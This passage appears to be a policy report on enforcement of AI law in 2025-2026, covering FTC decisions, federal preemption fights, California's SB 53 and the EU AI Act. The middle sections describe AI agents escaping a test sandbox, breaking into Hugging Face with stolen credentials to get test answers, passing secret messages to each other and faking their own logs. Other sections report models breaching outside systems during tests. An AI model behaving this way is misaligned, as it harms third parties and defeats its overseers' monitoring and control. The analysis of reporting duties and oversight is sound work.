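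The plan explains why the FTC reopened the Rytr case better than it explains why the agency removed the order, because Ferguson had reached the same view ten months before the plan. The decision fits Zachary Price's test for lawful discretion better than the SEC's dismissal of its case against Coinbase does, because the FTC gave written reasons specific to the case. Even so, nobody argued for keeping the order, since Rytr agreed to its removal and waived the usual procedure.

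The FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that lie about what their AI can do. The commissioners cited the order against DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer", as the kind of case they still support. In 2025 the agency also acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when, according to the FTC, it was right 53 percent of the time on general text. It also sued Air AI over promises about earnings and refunds. All three are ordinary false-advertising cases involving AI products.

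The FTC has shifted its enforcement on fake reviews from the AI toolmaker to the people who post them. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) notes that the agency wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against such reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of harm before calling an AI product unfair. This approach lets honest users keep a tool that a ban would take away. It also makes enforcement harder, because thousands of small sellers are harder to find than one toolmaker, and each seller faces little chance of a penalty.

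### Stopping the states

When a federal agency declines to enforce the law, state law still applies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill would not have repealed those laws, so Congress would in effect have imposed non-enforcement on the states. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that more than 260 state legislators and a number of state attorneys general objected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

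That November, House Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. Trump backed them, calling for a single federal standard in place of "50 State Regulatory Regimes". That attempt failed too, and on 11 December he signed an executive order instead. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Attorney General to set up a litigation task force. Attorney General Pamela Bondi created the task force the following January in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy.

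An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the task force's work with airline deregulation, where Congress itself displaced state rules, and notes that the task force changes nothing until it wins in court. One ground in Bondi's memo is that existing federal regulations override the state laws, a difficult argument when few such regulations cover AI. Federal inaction seldom overrides state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not stop a widower from suing an engine maker under state law. The Court accepted that an agency could displace state law by deciding, with authority from Congress, that something should stay unregulated, but found that the Coast Guard had not done so.

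The Justice Department has supported at least two challenges to state AI laws. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started both of them.

On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit xAI had filed on 9 April against Colorado's AI law, the only state AI law Trump had singled out in his executive order. The law required developers and users of AI systems in areas such as hiring and mortgages to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) reports that the department argued the law itself compelled discrimination, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department objected particularly to an exception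 for algorithms meant to increase diversity.

Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, which, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, will take effect on 1 January 2027. The federal government was only partly responsible for the change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law while they argued over changing it.

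xAI fared worse in the second case, over a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. It sued three days before the ban began on 1 August, and a judge denied its request to block the law. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a statement of interest, a brief from a government that is not a party to the case. The department argued that the state's definition of intimate body parts was broader than the federal one and could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. That breadth may be a drafting flaw, but a state law is not invalid just because it reaches further than a federal one. Minnesota cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children.

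In the summer, the FTC (2026) argued in a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's pushes companies to alter what their models say, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. In the agency's view, a company that secretly steers its model away from accurate answers may be deceiving its users. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, told the FTC that companies do not break section 5 by obeying state AI laws. The agency's theory is a stretch, because a company could obey the state law and tell its users how, which would remove the deception. The FTC also read section 5 much more cautiously when it cleared Rytr.

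### Bills to replace the state laws

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California (SB 53), New York and Illinois safety laws for the most advanced models, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Unlike this draft, the 2025 ban would have put nothing in place of the state laws.

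Safety groups still opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. After seven weeks of revisions, the sponsors introduced part of the draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override and mandatory independent audits. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still displaced state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

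Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block a model it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the senators had not published any text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

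### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Unless Congress passes it first, the FRONTIER Act lapses on 3 January with every other unfinished bill. Trump can veto whatever the new majority passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, cites the veto as a reason to expect a modest bill that both sides can accept. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

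So far, federal law has not displaced state AI laws. The Justice Department has one task force to challenge those laws. It set up another in November to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### Fifty regimes or none

Supporters of federal restraint make two distinct arguments. Wu's is that AI changes so fast that a rule written now may soon be useless or harmful, as some of the FDA's device rules arguably are for software that changes every few months. The other is that complying with fifty sets of rules requires legal spending that a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most bills never become law, and only three states had frontier safety laws for the Great American AI Act to absorb.

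The second argument supports having one national rule, not having no rule. The House and Senate drafts propose a national rule. The 2025 ban did not, and a lawsuit that strikes down a state law does not replace it with a federal one. State attorneys general do not object to federal rules as such. In September 2026, 26 of them, from both parties, asked Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

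Restraint weakens deterrence. The FTC's narrower reading of section 5 lowers the federal penalties that toolmakers can expect, and a successful challenge to a state law lowers the penalties they can expect from that state. Wu's argument also weakens with time because it covers only the period of high uncertainty, and Cortez's account of the FDA is a warning that agencies can let that period run for a long time.

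If a federal override covers only state AI laws, states can still use older laws against AI companies. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own states' courts under general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that they allege the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The June House draft would have overridden only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, so it probably would not have blocked these suits.

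## California's frontier AI law in its first year

Congress has passed no safety law for the most advanced AI models, but three states have, and California's was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required developers to bring in outside auditors every year and keep a "kill switch" for their models. SB 53 instead requires each company to write, publish and follow its own safety rules.

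### What the law requires

Most of the duties in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

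The legislature listed ten topics that a framework must address, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight. But the legislature set no standard for what a company must promise on each topic, so a company can comply by promising little, and each additional promise gives the state another commitment to enforce.

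| What the company must do | Who must do it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish major changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | On or before release | The public |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
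| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

A large developer that fails to file a required document or report, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts misstatements made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The TikTok law also leaves enforcement to one official, so under either law no customer, competitor or city can step in if that official does nothing.

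To enforce SB 53, the attorney general also has to find out about violations. The law bars developers from punishing employees who report dangers or violations to him, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the limit on which employees are covered was a late change and left out most people who work for AI companies.

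Legislators made several other late changes to reduce opposition, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists in its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm, which was the change that mattered most in July 2026.

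### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a combination of its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anything so that the results would be accurate. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet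 access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials, among other methods, to get in. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and shut the intrusion down itself.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's permission and published its findings in August. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. METR had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded.

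### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

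The first three did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI checked each element of the fourth in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the agents' conduct was deceptive. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they might have been using every available means, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide it. The law's exception for tests seemed less of an obstacle. KQED took the law to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena noted that the exception covers tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skill. They thought the last element was the hardest to satisfy, because stealing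 test answers falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They concluded that the answer to whether the state laws applied was "arguably 'no'".

METR's findings have since strengthened the case for deception, because an agent that fakes its own logs is hiding something. The element of increased risk also looks closer to being met than Arnold and Llerena allowed. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and escaped the developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the law lists. But as Arnold and Llerena point out, nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and the law does not define how much is "materially" more.

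The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend for AI companies to report every security breach they are involved in.

### A gap in the law or a choice not to enforce it

For the first three categories, officials could not have demanded a report, because the legislature had required injury, death or catastrophic harm first. SB 1047 might have filled this gap in the law. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, and Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the break-in.

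It is less clear whether the break-in falls under the fourth category. If it does, the state's decision not to ask for a report was non-enforcement. Snow's office only receives and reviews reports. It cannot sue, and its interpretation of the law does not bind the attorney general or a court. Still, the next company whose agents escape can cite Snow's remark as a reason not to file, so in practice it works like a published enforcement position.

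The position was defensible because a penalty case would have rested on an untested phrase and concerned a form OpenAI did not send, about facts it had published within days. Incidents that nobody published are harder cases. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the state is enforcing the reporting duties. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

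The duty to report on internal use is also weaker than it looks. Developers must submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, according to the text quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can give companies an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously.

### Risk tiers that OpenAI did not assign

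The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has tried to get the state to enforce the duty to follow a published framework. It first accused OpenAI in February 2026, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk and, according to Midas, released it without the safeguards it had promised for that level. OpenAI denied any violation and called its promise ambiguous. Midas replied that the company should then have clarified the wording before the release (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's office said it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

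The second accusation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May, as SB 53 requires. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers in every category, with safeguards to match. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tier for any of them. Midas counted at least three violations.

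OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its safety work. It said the newer document explains how those practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level, under the older framework.

But the older Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, according to Midas, and that was the danger the public had just seen. SB 53 also requires a large developer to include in each release report the results of the assessments it made under its framework. OpenAI probably broke its framework if it never assigned the tiers, and probably broke the duty to report if it assigned them but didn't publish them. Its best defence may be that the ratings it did publish contain the same information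 under different names. That could work for cyberattacks, but hardly for loss of control.

Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, stresses that the law is easy to obey because companies choose the rules and only have to follow them. That freedom also means other companies might draw the wrong lesson from the accusation and write vaguer frameworks, since a developer with a vaguer framework and no tiers could not have broken this promise.

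Attorney General Rob Bonta appears not to have answered the September accusation in public, and his office has announced no case over the missing tiers. Of everything SB 53 covers, this looks most like ordinary non-enforcement, because the duty is clear, the evidence is mostly on OpenAI's own website, and the office has only to decide whether to act. But less than three months have passed, and the office may still be investigating.

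### From investigation to lawsuit

In September, Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in, and at the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI. He also announced that his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that in the weeks before, the company missed or ignored signs that agents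 were already escaping and misusing other people's systems. OpenAI had recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing him, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be largely true, since a company can publish a great deal and still withhold the full list of incidents an investigator wants.

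The caption of California's suit against OpenAI cites two laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor Attorney General Bonta's opening account of the case mentions SB 53. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

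SB 53 may still enter the case indirectly. In its earlier *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, the California Attorney General's office noted that the Unfair Competition Law makes a breach of any other law "independently actionable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids. If he proves that those policies include the published framework, he could use the breach in this suit without suing under SB 53 itself.

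### Why the older laws were easier to use

SB 53 gave Bonta a weak claim over the break-in itself. He would have had to prove every element of the fourth category after another state office had announced that the event fell below the threshold, and he could have won at most $1 million for the missing report. A claim that OpenAI violated its framework would be better, but it would depend on the exact wording of the company's promises.

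The only remedy SB 53 gives for these breaches is a fine, whereas a judge can order a company to stop a practice under the Unfair Competition Law, or to remove the danger under nuisance law. Unfair Competition Law fines are smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

Deception is also easier to prove under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Unlike the Unfair Competition Law, SB 53 would require him to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk or the framework, and would let OpenAI reply that it had spoken reasonably and in good faith.

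Public nuisance is the more ambitious claim. It traditionally covers conditions that harm a whole community, such as a polluted river. California's courts have applied it more broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger, and they later settled for $305 million. Other states have been stricter. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it found that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. Hugging Face is one company, so Bonta has to persuade a judge that the testing endangers everyone with a computer on the internet. The admission about 80 losses of control will probably help him make that case more than the break-in will.

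The suit is a clear case of regulation by enforcement. No California rule states how securely a developer must contain a model during a test, and if Bonta wins, the judge's order will in effect become the rule. OpenAI can fairly argue that a court should not impose something similar to the mandatory audits and shutdown controls that the legislature considered and the governor vetoed. The best reply is that, by SB 53's own terms, its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

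Bonta also has an excuse that the Securities and Exchange Commission lacked when it sued crypto companies. The commission could have written rules but chose to bring cases. SB 53 does not let the attorney general define what counts as adequate containment or, after the late amendments, even adjust who the law covers. A lawsuit was nearly his only way to act on the break-in.

### OpenAI's claim that the state singled it out

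Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Whether this was selective enforcement depends on how similar the other incidents were.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A Meta model also broke into another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed a similar case involving its Gemini models (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). None of the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta triggered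 SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Bonta has announced no suit against Anthropic, Meta or Google.

The most important similarity between the cases is that a company's model broke into someone else's computers during a test. They differ in scale and in how the company behaved afterwards. OpenAI's attack involved hundreds of coordinated agents, the company did not notice until the victim told it, and by Bonta's account it then resisted his subpoenas. An enforcer with limited staff could reasonably start with OpenAI. The objection would probably fail in court, because judges usually require proof that similar violators went unpunished and that the enforcer had an improper motive, such as racial discrimination or retaliation for protected speech.

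Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under voluntary disclosure, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. If the case against OpenAI centres on the 80 incidents it admitted to, other companies' lawyers will advise them to count incidents less carefully. Requiring every developer to report would remove that penalty for candour.

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes a broader Federal Trade Commission investigation of several developers, including OpenAI, that reportedly became more serious at the end of September. The European Union has made its own inquiry into the same incidents.

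### Florida sued first

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, more than a month before the break-in became public. Florida has no frontier AI law like SB 53, so its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had to rely on general law. PPC Land (2026) reports ten claims in the complaint, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida named five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. It asked for damages, the company's profits, a court order and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

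The alleged harm is quite different from the harm in California. According to EPIC's (2026) summary of the suit, Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped people plan killings and offered instructions to children who were considering suicide. The people allegedly harmed were users of a finished product or those users' victims. In California the victim was another company, and the danger came from models that OpenAI was still testing and had not yet sold.

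Both states nevertheless chose the same two main theories, deception and public nuisance. Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat, so the suits do not follow party lines, and eight more states sued OpenAI in October under similar consumer laws. Florida's case weakens OpenAI's claim that California singled it out, if OpenAI means that Bonta had a motive of his own, but it also supports the claim in that so many states have sued the same company. This might simply be because ChatGPT has more users than its rivals and therefore more injured customers.

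General consumer laws are also harder for the federal government to override. The June House draft, for example, could have ended much of SB 53 without affecting either of these suits.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August. The company had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The reversal may well be sincere, since the July break-in embarrassed the company and surprised many of its staff. It also serves OpenAI's interests, because a reporting duty that covers every developer would put its rivals' failures on the same record as its own and would be a relatively small burden on a company that has already published its incidents.

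Arnold and Llerena have proposed provisions for a stricter law. Developers would report thefts of models and losses of control even if nobody was hurt, and would tell the state more about models they have not released. A state agency could refine the reporting duty by regulation and investigate reports that lack enough detail. To balance these requirements, the proposal includes confidentiality and longer deadlines for less urgent events.

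The legislature does not seem to have changed the law in 2026. OpenAI's request became public on about 25 August, only days before the end-of-month deadline for passing bills.

When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of only part of the law. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in July. Only the legislature can change that definition, and its new session opens on 7 December 2026.

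## The EU's grace period and first demands on AI developers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gave AI developers a year in which nobody could fine them for ignoring duties that were already in force. California's attorney general, by contrast, could enforce SB 53 from the day it took effect.

The Act calls models such as GPT and Claude "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Their providers had to start complying with their duties under the Act on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office, but it gained the power to do so only on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

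Lawmakers wrote this grace period into the Act, so no new commissioner could cut it short. A developer that ignored its duties in late 2025 was still breaking the law, much as Apple and Google were when they carried TikTok, but the EU legislature had agreed to delay enforcement.

### The code and what its signatories got

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used to train its models. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations.

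These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice that spells them out. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It came out in July 2025, weeks before the duties began.

According to Tech Policy Press, the signatories to the code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

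The Commission offered signatories leniency for the first year. In its announcement, which EUbusiness reprinted, it promised that the AI Office would work closely with providers, "in particular those who adhere to" the code, to help them comply. It also said it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not reprimand them for violating the Act.

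This promise gave signatories little extra protection, because the Commission could not fine anyone that year, and Meta was as safe from a penalty as OpenAI. Signing has a more lasting benefit under the Act, which requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing also commits a company to more specific requirements than the Act's. For example, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

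### What the AI Office can do now

The AI Office's powers run roughly from mild to severe:

1. It can request documents and information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that it can fine a company just for refusing.
2. It can evaluate a model and demand access to it, mainly when the documents do not settle whether the company is complying or when it suspects a systemic risk.
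3. It can tell a company to comply with a duty or to reduce a risk.
4. It can tell a company to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act says the Commission may "request" the third and fourth steps, but a company can also be fined for ignoring such a request.

The Commission did not plan to start using all its enforcement powers at once. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it described "technical compliance dialogues", its private talks with developers, as its "first tool of choice". It said these talks would continue and probably intensify after August 2026, and that it might use formal powers where talks were not enough.

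Those talks led developers to notify the Commission of their most advanced models and discuss how they assessed risks before it could compel them to. Stan reports that Anthropic shared its Mythos model with the EU in June 2026, only after months of requests.

### The first requests

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers,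 so he was in a position to know.

Virkkunen described two sets of questions. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked:

- how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions.

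Virkkunen said that not every provider got a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. In effect, the Commission set an enforcement priority by sparing companies that had talked to it the formal letter, or at least part of it. This makes sensible use of a small staff and gives companies a reason to talk. But the talks are private, so outsiders learn the least about the companies in closest contact with the regulator.

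If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a further one, and a company that ignores that too risks a fine, according to Euractiv.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public shortly before the new powers took effect. Reuters reported on 31 July that the Commission was already in talks with both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

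By September the Commission sounded impatient. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for these providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Two earlier OpenAI incidents had also come to light. In May its models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. In the other incident, agents passed messages to one another through a dormant German wiki for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and it then emerged that the company had filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's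 *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, which determines whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

Even a company trying to meet the code's deadlines might not have known when to report the wiki. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. California's law has a similar gap.

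In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more pointed requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing a Commission spokesperson, says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

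On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, it had requested information but had not announced using any of its other four powers.

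The timing will complicate any attempt by the Commission to issue fines. The break-ins it asked about all happened before 2 August 2026. Companies already had duties at the time, but the Commission could not fine them until that date. EU law generally disfavors retroactive punishment, and a company's lawyers would surely raise this. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after 2 August, such as a report that was still missing or a risk assessment that nobody had updated. Misleading answers to its requests would be the simplest to penalize.

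### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

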